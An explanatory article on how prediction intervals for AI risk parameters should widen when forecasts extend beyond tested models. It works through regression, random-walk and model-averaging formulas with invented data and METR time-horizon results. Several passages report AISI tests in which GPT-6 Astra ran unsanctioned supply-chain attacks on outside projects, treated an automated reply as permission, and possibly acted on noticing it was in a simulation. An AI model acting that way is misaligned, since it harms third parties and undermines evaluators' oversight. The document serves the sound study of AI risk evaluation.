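# How prediction intervals for AI risk should widen beyond the observed data

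## What is being predicted, and when does a prediction leave the data?

A quantitative risk estimate for an AI system is calculated from risk parameters, which are numbers such as how often the system takes an unsanctioned harmful action or how often a monitor catches the action in time. Evaluators can measure some risk parameters by testing an AI model (a trained AI system) many times. They cannot test a model more capable than any yet built, so they have to predict its risk parameters from the models they have tested, and each prediction needs an error range. How wide should that range be, and how much wider should it get as the untested model differs more from the tested ones?

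On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published measurements of how often AI models carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, asked it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and looked for attacks on outside projects that had no part in the task (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The tests were simulated, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. This risk parameter differed widely between models. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). GPT-5.5 completed none, on a smaller set of tests.

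A straight line through the two rates eventually passes 100%, which no rate can exceed. The rate rose by 22.9 percentage points from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, so the line would put a successor equally far beyond Astra at 52%, and a model three steps after that at 121%. The usual remedy is to draw the line in logits. The logit of a rate p is the natural logarithm of its odds, log(p/(1−p)). It is 0 at a rate of 50%, falls without limit as the rate approaches 0% and rises without limit as the rate approaches 100%, so a straight line in logits always converts back into a possible rate. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate has a logit of −2.70 and Astra's has a logit of −0.89. One more equal step would put the same successor at +0.93, or 72%.

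So two reasonable lines through the same two measurements disagree by 20 percentage points at the next step. Both lines pass exactly through both points, which leaves no misfit from which to estimate an error. GPT-5.5's measured rate of zero helps only a little, partly because zero has no finite logit. Also, an equal step backwards along the logit line would put GPT-5.5 at about 1%, and a small set of tests could well show no attacks at that rate.

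### An invented data set

Nine invented AI models make the arithmetic easier to follow. They have capability scores from 1 to 9, one at each whole number, and for each there is a measured misbehaviour rate, the share of test runs in which it took a harmful unsanctioned action. The straight line that best fits the nine rates, in logits, is

logit(p) = −6 + 0.4x

where x is the capability score. Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.5. The residual standard deviation, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the line, is 0.5 logits. At score 9 a miss of that size in either direction means a rate of 5% or 13% where the line gives 8.3%.

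| Capability score | Fitted logit | Fitted misbehaviour rate | Where the score lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.6 | 0.4% | lowest score in the data |
| 5 | −4.0 | 1.8% | middle of the data |
| 9 | −2.4 | 8.3% | highest score in the data |
| 12 | −1.2 | 23% | 3 points beyond the data |
| 15 | 0 | 50% | 6 points beyond the data |

The same formula produces all five rates, but the last two, 23% and 50%, are for inputs outside the range of 1 to 9, where data can occur. Statisticians call this range the support, and a prediction outside it is an extrapolation.

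The boundary is harder to see when there is more than one input. If every high-scoring AI model in a data set was expensive to train, then a high-scoring model that was cheap to train lies outside the support, even though the data include other models with the same cost or the same score.

### Distance depends on the axis

Forecasting from real AI models, rather than invented scores, requires choosing what to put on the horizontal axis. Release date is the simplest candidate. Training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is another. A capability index combines results on many benchmarks into one score. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked,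 Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) see predictive signal in compute trends because these follow from hardware economics. They are warier of benchmarks because the leading ones often saturate within two years of release. An index built on saturated benchmarks gives the strongest AI models similar scores, so a large gain in capability looks small.

How far a prediction reaches beyond the data can depend on the choice of axis. Suppose that the nine invented AI models came out at three-month intervals, in order of score, and that a tenth arrives three months after the last with a score of 12. By date, the tenth model is one step beyond a range of eight steps, but by score it is three steps beyond. The scale of a single axis also matters. If training compute in a data set spans a factor of 1,000, an AI model with ten times the compute of the largest lies beyond the data by a third of the observed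 range on a logarithmic axis, and by about nine times the observed range on a linear one.

The two OpenAI models in the supply-chain tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, are a similar case. They came out within months of each other, and AISI also ran them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the designers had planted no route for an attacker, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. AISI had predicted that no AI model released in 2026 would break in. A pass-or-fail test exaggerates such a gap, since a modest improvement can be enough to turn a fail into a pass. Still, the number of months between their releases would have been a poor measure of how far apart the two models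 were on this test.

Another weakness of capability scores is that they depend on how evaluators run the test. AISI found that raising the cap on an AI agent's compute during an evaluation changes both its measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Developers can plan a model's release date or compute budget, but nobody knows its score before it exists. A prediction of 23% at score 12 is conditional on the score turning out to be 12, so a forecast for "the next AI model" also has to include uncertainty about the score.

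A prediction can also leave the data when the number of queries grows but the AI model stays the same. An evaluator may run an AI model a thousand times before release, after which its users run it a hundred million times. The difficulty is then predicting behaviours too rare to have appeared in the test, and researchers have separate methods for forecasting these from query counts. Moving from score 9 to score 12, however, means making predictions about a different AI model. A million extra runs on the nine tested AI models would measure their own rates almost perfectly but would provide no observations at score 12.

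### Kinds of interval

Several kinds of error range have similar names but different meanings. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as the true rate of one AI model under one set of test conditions. If its assumptions hold, the method for calculating a 95% confidence interval produces a range that contains the true value in 95% of repetitions of the whole exercise.

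According to Constantin, when AISI told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, complete attacks in the ten scenarios most likely to trigger one fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are 39% to 65% under the original wording and 3% to 19% under the clearer one. Both are probably a little too narrow, because the calculation treats runs of the same scenario as independent. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. The change in wording altered the attack rate by more than the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the main results, so a risk parameter has to specify the conditions as well as the AI model.

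Neither interval accounts for a flaw in the test itself. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), the institute's technical report, gives particular weight to simulation awareness, the possibility that Astra behaved as it did because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation. AISI thinks this may have driven some of the behaviour. More runs in the same simulation would narrow the confidence interval but would not reduce that doubt.

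A prediction interval is a range that should contain one new observation with a stated probability. It has to be wider than a confidence interval for the average, because individual AI models scatter around the average. If we knew the line in the invented data exactly, the confidence interval for the average rate at score 5 would shrink to the single value 1.8%. The next AI model with a score of 5 would still fall about half a logit from the line. If these deviations were normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval for its rate would run from 0.7% to 4.7%. Risk estimates usually need the prediction interval, because the public is exposed to the particular AI model that a developer releases.

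To compute a credible interval in Bayesian statistics, the analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it on the data. A 95% credible interval then contains the unknown quantity with 95% probability, given the prior and the other assumptions. A reasonable prior has little effect where data are plentiful, but at score 15, where there are none, it can determine most of the interval's width.

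Coverage is the share of cases in which a method's intervals contain the true value. Intervals labeled 95% may contain it only 60% of the time, and the only direct way to measure coverage is to compare many intervals with actual outcomes. There is almost no such record for forecasts of advanced AI, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

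### Four ways to be wrong at score 12

The prediction of 23% at score 12 can be wrong because of sampling noise, uncertain coefficients, an unknown trend shape, or a change in how developers train AI models. Data between scores 1 and 9 are a good guide to the size of only some of these errors.

Sampling noise, the error from measuring a rate with a finite number of runs, is the easiest to estimate because its size follows from the counts. If each invented rate came from 5,000 runs, this noise would be about 0.1 logits at score 5 and 0.2 at score 1, where misbehaviour is rarer. Most of the residual standard deviation of 0.5 would then reflect real differences between AI models that the capability score does not capture. More runs would reduce the sampling noise but not these differences. The size of the differences can be estimated from the nine points, within the range they cover.

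The coefficients −6 and 0.4 are estimates, and nine other AI models with the same scores would have produced a slightly different line. We can again use the scatter to estimate how different, provided that the true curve is straight in logits. The effect of this difference grows with distance. Tilting the line around score 5 to a slope of 0.45 raises the predicted rate from 8.3% to 10% at score 9, and from 50% to 62% at score 15. The standard formula for a regression interval includes this effect.

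The trend shape is the mathematical form that an analyst assumes for the curve, such as a straight line, a quadratic or an S-curve. Data inside the range can rule out a shape that fits badly between scores 1 and 9, but a straight line fits the nine points no better than a curve that follows it up to score 9 and then flattens or turns sharply upwards. A formal proof shows that more data from the same range cannot settle which shape is right without a further assumption about the curve. The curve of capability over time is also uncertain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. A forecast of misbehaviour by date carries both this uncertainty and the uncertainty about how misbehaviour varies with capability.

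A change in training is harder still, because it can shift the misbehaviour rate at any given score. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, the techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. These techniques also affect behaviour, so two models with equal scores can misbehave at quite different rates. Even the direction of the shift is uncertain. OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, while AISI ranked the two models in the opposite order on simulated supply-chain attacks. Both results can be correct, since they concern different risk parameters, but a forecaster who assumed that every kind of misbehaviour rises with capability would have been wrong about one of them.

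If developers changed their methods several times while the nine AI models were appearing, the residual scatter already includes the typical effect of such a change, but not the effect of a larger one. A break in the trend can also be hard to identify afterward. On its narrow suite of cyber tasks, AISI found that the length of task AI models can complete has been doubling at an increasing rate, and that recent models exceeded the earlier trends. The curve may always have been steeper than a constant doubling time implies, or training may have changed. Both explanations fit the same points, but they lead to different forecasts.

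A new AI model may also misbehave in a way that earlier models did not, which leaves forecasters no past rate to extrapolate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval. The two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, never asked. A forecaster with complete records of those two models would have had no data on how often a model mistakes an automated message for consent.

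## Why does a regression interval widen, and how fast?

The standard prediction interval for a straight line covers two of the possible errors in the forecast of 23% at score 12: the scatter of individual AI models around the line and the uncertainty in the line's two coefficients. It assumes that each measured logit is the value on a true straight line plus a random error, and that these errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread at every score.

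### Building the formula

A least-squares line always passes through the average point of the data, which in the invented data set is score 5 and logit −4. We can therefore describe the fitted line by its height at that point and its slope:

fitted value at x₀ = ȳ + b(x₀ − x̄)

Here x₀ is the new AI model's score, x̄ and ȳ are the mean score and mean logit, and b is the slope. If the errors have standard deviation σ, the mean of n logits has variance σ²/n and the slope has variance σ²/Sxx, where Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from their mean. For scores 1 to 9, these squares are 16, 9, 4, 1, 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, so Sxx = 60.

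An error in the height shifts the whole line up or down by the same amount. An error in the slope makes no difference at score 5, but elsewhere it moves the line in proportion to x₀ − x̄. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to σ²(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx). The new AI model's own error is independent of the other nine and adds another σ². Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 9* (2015) reaches the same total by the same steps.

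Nobody knows σ, so analysts replace it with the residual standard deviation s. Since s is itself uncertain, they also replace the normal multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one from Student's t distribution. The interval becomes

fitted value ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx)

Under the square root, the 1 accounts for scatter, 1/n for uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope. Statisticians call the sum of the last two terms the leverage of x₀. With nine points and two fitted coefficients, t is 2.365 for a 95% interval. Here s is 0.5.

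| Capability score | Leverage | Half-width in logits | Fitted rate | 95% prediction interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 1.25 | 1.8% | 0.5–6.0% |
| 9 | 0.38 | 1.39 | 8.3% | 2.2–26.7% |
| 12 | 0.93 | 1.64 | 23% | 5.5–60.9% |
| 15 | 1.78 | 1.97 | 50% | 12.2–87.8% |

At score 5, the interval was 0.7% to 4.7% when we assumed we knew the line and σ exactly. It widens to 0.5% to 6.0% mostly because estimating σ from nine points requires a larger multiplier.

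To get the last column, we add and subtract the half-width in logits, then convert the two endpoints back into rates. This works because the logit always rises with the rate, so a rate lies between the converted endpoints exactly when its logit lies between the original ones. Averages do not convert this way, so the 23% at score 12 is the median of the forecast but not its mean, which is slightly higher.

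### Nearly flat inside, proportional to distance far outside

The half-width grows by only 11% from the middle of the data to the edge. Between scores 12 and 15 it grows by 0.11 logits per point, three times as fast as between 5 and 9. Growth is slow near the mean because the 1 under the square root outweighs the other terms. Far from the mean, the squared distance dominates, and its square root is the distance itself, so the growth rate approaches a constant t·s/√Sxx, or 0.153 logits per point. Uncertainty about the line's position equals the scatter of AI models around the line at a score of about 12.3, and exceeds it at higher scores.

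A larger Sxx slows the widening. If four of the nine AI models had a score of 1, four had a score of 9 and one had a score of 5, Sxx would be 128 and the half-width at score 15 would fall from 1.97 to 1.63. Putting scores at the extremes narrows the interval most, but here it leaves only one AI model in the middle, which makes the data poor for checking whether the line is straight.

Leverage also helps when there are several inputs, because it measures how unusual a combination of inputs is, such as high capability with cheap training. By this measure, a prediction is an extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the largest leverage in the data (0.38 here).

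The interval widens without limit in logits, but in percentage points it eventually shrinks. At score 20 it runs from 35% to 99%, and at score 30 from 88% to almost 100%. It shrinks because the slope is clearly positive, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.55, so even the lower limit of the prediction eventually climbs towards 100%. The formula therefore gives a nearly certain forecast for an AI model 21 points beyond the data, based on nine AI models that span 8 points. Few people would accept that forecast, mainly because they would doubt that the line stays straight.

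### More data can remove the widening

Suppose evaluators had tested 900 AI models, 100 at each score from 1 to 9, and found the same line and the same scatter. The half-width would barely grow, from 0.98 logits at score 5 to 0.99 at score 15, where the interval would run from 27% to 73%. The formula widens the interval with distance only because limited data leave the coefficients uncertain. It doesn't account for the possibility that the relationship changes beyond score 9.

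The Carnegie Mellon lecture fits a straight line to deaths in Chicago as a function of temperature, using thousands of observations. The line's confidence limits are narrow and widen towards the extremes, but not enough to include the estimate from a flexible curve fitted to the same data. The lecture takes this as a sign that the line is systematically wrong at high temperatures. A statistician can see this mistake because the data include hot days, but score 12 is outside the range of the nine AI models, so their data could not reveal a similar mistake there.

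Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* allows the prediction interval formula only when x₀ is within the scope of the fitted relationship. It also warns that a prediction interval depends strongly on the errors being normally distributed, more than a confidence interval for the average does. More data bring the average of many errors closer to a normal distribution, but a forecast for one AI model includes a single error that is not averaged with others.

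Intervals can also be too narrow because analysts usually choose a formula after looking at the data. In *Prediction Intervals*, Chatfield (1998) observes that the most common intervals are conditional on a best-fitting formula and tend to be too narrow, because forecasts are often less accurate on new cases than the original fit suggests. If someone tried a straight line, a line in the logarithm of the score and a quadratic, then kept whichever left the smallest residuals, s would be small partly because of that choice.

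A 95% prediction interval should contain the new result in 95% of repetitions in which we draw nine new AI models, fit a new line and predict one further AI model. A risk analyst, however, uses one line for many predictions. If its slope is too low, the forecasts at 12, 13, 14 and 15 will all tend to be too low. Five intervals from the same fit could easily all miss on the same side, which would be very unlikely if each had an independent 5% chance of missing.

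### A trend that drifts at random

The straight-line assumption implies that if one AI model misbehaves more than its score suggests, the next is no more or less likely to do so. This is doubtful when developers reuse training data and methods. A random walk with drift is the opposite extreme, because its shocks never fade. Each logit equals the previous logit plus an average step, called the drift, and a new random shock. If one AI model's logit is half a unit higher than expected, the expected logits of all its successors rise by half a unit.

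Let σ now stand for the standard deviation of one shock. A forecast h steps ahead starts at the last observation and adds h times the estimated drift. It can go wrong in two ways. The h future shocks accumulate, and their variances add up to hσ². The drift is also uncertain. As the average of m observed steps it has variance σ²/m, and the forecast multiplies its error by h, which contributes h²σ²/m. The forecast variance is therefore

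σ²(h + h²/m)

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives this formula for technology costs. Nine AI models give eight steps, so m = 8. The variance is 4.1σ² at score 12, three steps beyond the last observation, and 10.5σ² at score 15, six steps beyond it.

To compare these intervals with the regression interval, we need a plausible σ. When we fit straight lines to nine-point random walks, shocks with a σ of about 0.58 logits typically leave a residual standard deviation of 0.5. We also assume that the last measured rate lies on the line and that the estimated drift is 0.4. The random walk's 95% interval then has a half-width of 2.8 logits at score 12 and 4.5 at score 15, compared with 1.64 and 1.97 for the regression. The central forecasts are still 23% and 50%, but the interval runs from 1.8% to 83% at score 12, and at score 15 it covers almost every possible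 rate, from 1.1% to 98.9%.

Extra data also help less with a random walk than with a regression. Doubling the number of AI models at the same spacing would double the range too, so Sxx would grow about eightfold and the standard error of a regression slope would fall by about 65%. For a random walk, the standard error of the drift would fall by only about 30%. The average step depends only on the first and last observations, because those between them cancel out. Even if we knew the drift exactly, the term hσ² would remain, so the interval would still widen with the square root of the distance.

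Both formulas contain a squared distance, so both half-widths grow in proportion to distance far from the data. The intervals can still be too narrow. A random walk allows for shocks to the level of misbehaviour but assumes a constant average step, or drift. Farmer and Lafond point out that if the drift varies over time, the forecast variance can grow faster than h².

It is hard to tell from the data which description is right, because a straight line fits a random walk deceptively well. Nelson and Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied regressions of random walks with no drift. A line in time accounted for about 44% of the variation on average, however long the series was, and the residuals showed only about 14% as much variation as the original series. An analyst who took those residuals as the forecast error would make the interval far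 too narrow and center it on a trend that did not exist. The usual significance tests would not prevent this mistake, because they were strongly biased towards finding a trend.

Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, examined the same problem mathematically and found the Durbin–Watson statistic a useful check. This statistic is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring residuals, divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It is close to 2 when errors are independent and close to 0 for a long random walk. With only nine points, it averages about 2.3 for independent errors and roughly 1.5 for a random walk, and it varies so much between data sets that it would often fail to separate the two. Most of Farmer and Lafond's cost series were also too short for formal tests of this kind. A forecaster with nine AI models has to decide on other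 grounds how much of a deviation persists.

### Partly correlated errors

Most real cases probably lie between independent errors and a random walk. Suppose deviations from the line have a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring AI models, 0.25 between models two apart, and so on. The regression interval is then wrong in three ways.

The residuals understate the errors, because a run of high or low deviations pulls the fitted line towards it. A residual standard deviation of 0.5 would typically correspond to a true error of about 0.61. The slope is also less certain than the formula implies, because nine correlated observations contain less information than nine independent ones. Its standard error rises from 0.065 to about 0.11. Finally, the most recent deviation carries over into the near future. A forecaster could use this to improve the forecast, but the standard formula ignores it. Overall,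 typical forecast errors at score 12 are about 40% larger than the formula implies, so the half-width should be about 2.3 logits rather than 1.64.

The shocks in a random walk can also be correlated. A developer might adopt a new training method over several releases, so that one unusually large step makes the next likely to be large too. Farmer and Lafond extend their formula to this case. The correlation between neighbouring shocks that best matched the forecast errors in their technology cost data was about 0.45. At m = 8, this correlation raises the forecast variance from 4.1σ² to 6.5σ² three steps ahead and from 10.5σ² to 17.9σ² six steps ahead. Technology costs may be a poor guide to the correlation for misbehaviour rates, but assuming zero correlation also requires a reason.

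### Errors in the capability score

Capability scores are estimates, though we have treated them as exact so far. Their errors affect both the regression line and where the new AI model falls on it.

Random errors in the nine scores make the fitted line too flat, because they spread the measured scores more widely than the true ones. In the running example, the measured scores have a variance of 7.5. If each included an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the true variance would be about 6.5, and a fitted slope of 0.40 would correspond to a true slope of about 0.46. Correcting the slope raises the predicted rate from 8.3% to 10% at a score of 9, from 23% to 32% at a true score of 12, and from 50% to 65% at 15. The flatter line still works for predicting new AI models within the range from equally noisy scores. Beyond the range, its forecasts are biased towards low rates,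 so a symmetrical interval around them is also centred too low.

Uncertainty about the new AI model's score is easier to include. A one-point error in x₀ moves the prediction by b logits, so we add b² times the variance of the score to the variance of the forecast. If the score is 12 with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval's half-width rises from 1.64 to about 2.5 logits.

Time horizons are an example of how such errors arise. METR, a non-profit research organisation, gives AI models about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and compares their success with the time that skilled people need. For each model it fits a curve in which the logit of the success rate falls linearly with the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the fitted success rate is 50%. A forecaster who uses time horizons as capability scores therefore uses the results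 of one regression as the inputs to another.

In a March 2026 note, *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results*, METR tested how much its results depend on its own choices. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 12 hours. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so few tasks constrain the far end of the curve for such a strong AI model. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this was a strictly better performance. Occasional failures at very easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it fell to 50% success at a longer task length.

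Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR's published intervals, which it makes by resampling the tasks, contain most of these alternative estimates. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of error than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction.

The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Where no valid timing exists, it uses expert estimates, 80% of which it estimates fall within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because large positive errors push tasks to the top of the list. This inflates the horizons of the strongest AI models.

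To estimate how much noise in the task lengths inflates the horizons, METR added more noise, measured how far the horizons rose, and extended that trend back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact figure because the method is an extrapolation, and it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. In a cruder check, METR capped all task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

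These corrections look large in hours but smaller on the logarithmic axis that forecasters use. A 36% fall is about two-thirds of a doubling, and GPT-4's 4 minutes and Opus 4.6's 12 hours are seven and a half doublings apart. METR found that the noise made little difference to the estimates for AI models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the correction mainly affects the top of the range. In the invented data, an equivalent correction would move the strongest AI model from score 9 to about 8.3 and leave the others unchanged. The predicted rate at score 12 would rise from 23% to 26%, which is well inside the regression interval.

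### A stretched axis

Even a perfectly measured score can have unequal units. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to see how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. It used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. The analysis let difficulty follow a flexible curve that could never fall as human time increased, rather than assuming a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of human time.

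The curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI models. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

By all twelve of their measures, Nguyen and Fithian's method predicted success on held-out tasks better than a straight line did. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models the advantage was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. METR's figures matched their ability estimates almost perfectly after a change of scale, so METR's chart may track ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

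Changing the units of the score does not affect the regression interval. If we double every score or add 10 to it, (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx and the predicted rate stay the same. Stretching or compressing only part of the scale changes both the centre of the forecast and its width. Suppose that one point of score beyond 9 represents twice as much real capability as one point inside the data. The formula should then treat an AI model with a score of 12 as if it had scored 15, which gives an interval of 12–88% instead of 5.5–61%. If a point beyond 9 represents only half as much capability, the formula should treat the AI model as if it had scored 10.5, and the interval is 3.5–43%.

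Nguyen and Fithian could detect the flat stretch because METR had many tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. They see no reason to expect that new tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours would follow the same relationship. The curve might be unusually flat or steep there, and an analysis that assumes a straight line would not reveal it. The strongest AI models have already come close to this task-length limit. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

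A forecaster can include uncertainty about the capability axis by giving a distribution to the amount of real capability that each point represents beyond score 9. Suppose this amount has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. These values are a judgement rather than an estimate, but they are hardly extreme, since the amount was close to zero along part of the real axis. At h points beyond the data, the AI model's true position then has a standard deviation of 0.5h points, which adds (0.4 × 0.5h)² to the variance in logits. The half-width rises from 1.64 to about 2.2 logits at score 12, and from 1.97 to about 3.5 at score 15, where the interval for the rate is 3% to 97%. Two-thirds of the variance at score 15 comes from uncertainty about the axis. Further misbehaviour tests on the nine AI models would not reduce that part. Reducing it would take harder capability tests, with enough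 tasks beyond the present range to show how much real capability a point represents there.

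## What if several trend shapes fit the data equally well?

The forecast of 23% at score 12 assumes that the logit of the misbehaviour rate keeps rising in a straight line. The nine invented AI models fit a gently bending curve about as well. If we add a squared term and refit, we get

logit(p) = −6 + 0.4x + 0.03[(x − 5)² − 6.67]

The 6.67 is the average of (x − 5)² over the nine scores, and subtracting it leaves the line's two coefficients unchanged. The estimated curvature, 0.03, has a standard error of 0.028, so it is only about one standard error from zero. Between scores 1 and 9, the line and the quadratic differ by at most 0.28 logits, about half the usual scatter of AI models around either one. The gap grows to 1.27 logits at score 12 and 2.8 logits at score 15, where the line gives a rate of 50% and the quadratic gives 94%.

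The quadratic also has a much wider prediction interval, because the effect of an error in the curvature grows with the square of the distance from the data. At score 15, the quadratic's forecast is 2.8 ± 6.8 logits, or 2% to almost 100%, while the line's is 0 ± 2.0 logits, or 12% to 88%.

### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging keeps both shapes and weights them. (The "model" in the name is a statistical formula, here a trend shape.) The analyst gives each shape a prior probability, and the data then update it:

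weight of shape k = (prior of k × marginal likelihood of k) / (sum of the same product over all shapes)

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a shape, averaged over the prior for that shape's coefficients. Averaging penalises flexible shapes. A quadratic can bend in many ways, most of which would miss the nine points badly, and this lowers its average. The final forecast is a mixture of the shapes' predictive distributions. With two shapes weighted 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.6 times the first distribution plus 0.4 times the second.

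Marginal likelihoods can be hard to calculate, so analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For regressions with normal errors,

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals, n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients. The marginal likelihood is then roughly proportional to exp(−BIC/2). In the running example, RSS is 1.75 for the line and 1.47 for the quadratic. The better fit lowers the quadratic's BIC by 1.55, but its extra coefficient adds ln 9, or 2.20. It ends up 0.65 worse, so with equal priors its weight is exp(−0.32), or 0.72, times that of the line. The weights come to 0.58 for the line and 0.42 for the quadratic.

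The variance of the mixture has two parts:

total variance = Σ wₖVₖ + Σ wₖ(mₖ − m̄)²

Here wₖ, Vₖ and mₖ are the weight, variance and central forecast of shape k, and m̄ is the weighted average of the central forecasts. The left-hand sum is the average variance within shapes, and the right-hand sum is the variance between shapes. For two shapes, the variance between them is w₁w₂(m₁ − m₂)².

| Capability score | Line (logits) | Quadratic (logits) | Variance within shapes | Variance between shapes | Total variance |
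|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.0 | −4.2 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 9 | −2.4 | −2.1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 12 | −1.2 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.39 | 1.47 |
| 15 | 0 | 2.8 | 3.61 | 1.91 | 5.52 |

Within the range of the data, the choice of shape hardly matters. By a score of 15, the disagreement between the two central forecasts contributes more than twice the line's variance of 0.69. Most of the total variance still comes from within the quadratic, whose own variance is 3.61, nearly all of it due to uncertain curvature. Adding a flexible shape to the list therefore widens a forecast even if the shape's central curve agrees with the others.

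The mixture is lopsided, so its interval has to be calculated from the full distribution rather than from the variance. At score 12, the median is 29% and the 95% interval is 4.8% to 93%, compared with 5.5% to 61% for the line alone. Almost all the widening is upwards because the only alternative considered curves upwards. At score 15, the interval is 7% to almost 100%.

### Vague priors can make a forecast too confident

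The weights depend heavily on the prior for the coefficients, even where that prior barely affects the fitted curve. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, describe a coefficient whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 is practically flat over that range. Raising the standard deviation to 100 or 1,000 leaves it practically flat, but divides the posterior probability of the formula containing that coefficient by about 10 or 100, respectively.

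The same thing happens with the nine AI models. If the prior for the curvature is normal and centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the quadratic gets a weight of about 31%. The weight falls to 5% at a standard deviation of 1 and to 0.5% at 10. The quadratic's forecast at score 15 stays between 2.6 and 2.8 logits with all three priors. A very wide prior therefore narrows the combined interval here, because it gives nearly all the weight to the line, even though such a prior looks cautious.

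Calculating what a prior implies on the observed scale helps show whether it is reasonable. A curvature of 1 would add more than 9 logits at score 9, which is absurd for these data, so a prior standard deviation of 1 is far too wide. BIC doesn't require choosing a prior, but it has one built in that is roughly as informative as a single observation.

Analysts can sometimes do without weights. The line is a quadratic with zero curvature, so we could fit only the quadratic and give its curvature a prior centred on zero. With a prior standard deviation of 0.05, the variance at score 15 is 6.0, close to the mixture's 5.5. Yao and colleagues prefer to expand the model in this way where it is practical. This is harder for shapes with little in common, such as a quadratic and an S-curve, and the result still depends on the width of the prior.

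### Four curves through METR's data

METR's time horizons are an example. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, refitted METR's task results with item-response theory, the method that Nguyen and Fithian used. Moss gave each task a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply the task separates strong AI models from weak ones. Average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, but tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. Moss estimated all of this jointly with a trend in ability over release dates, whereas METR first estimates each horizon and then fits a line through the estimates.

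Moss tried four shapes for the trend. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. A quadratic allows growth to accelerate, a power law can bend either way, and an S-curve has a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave quite different forecasts for when AI models would reach a given 50% time horizon.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon: mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean date (95% interval) |
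|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never reached | almost never reached |

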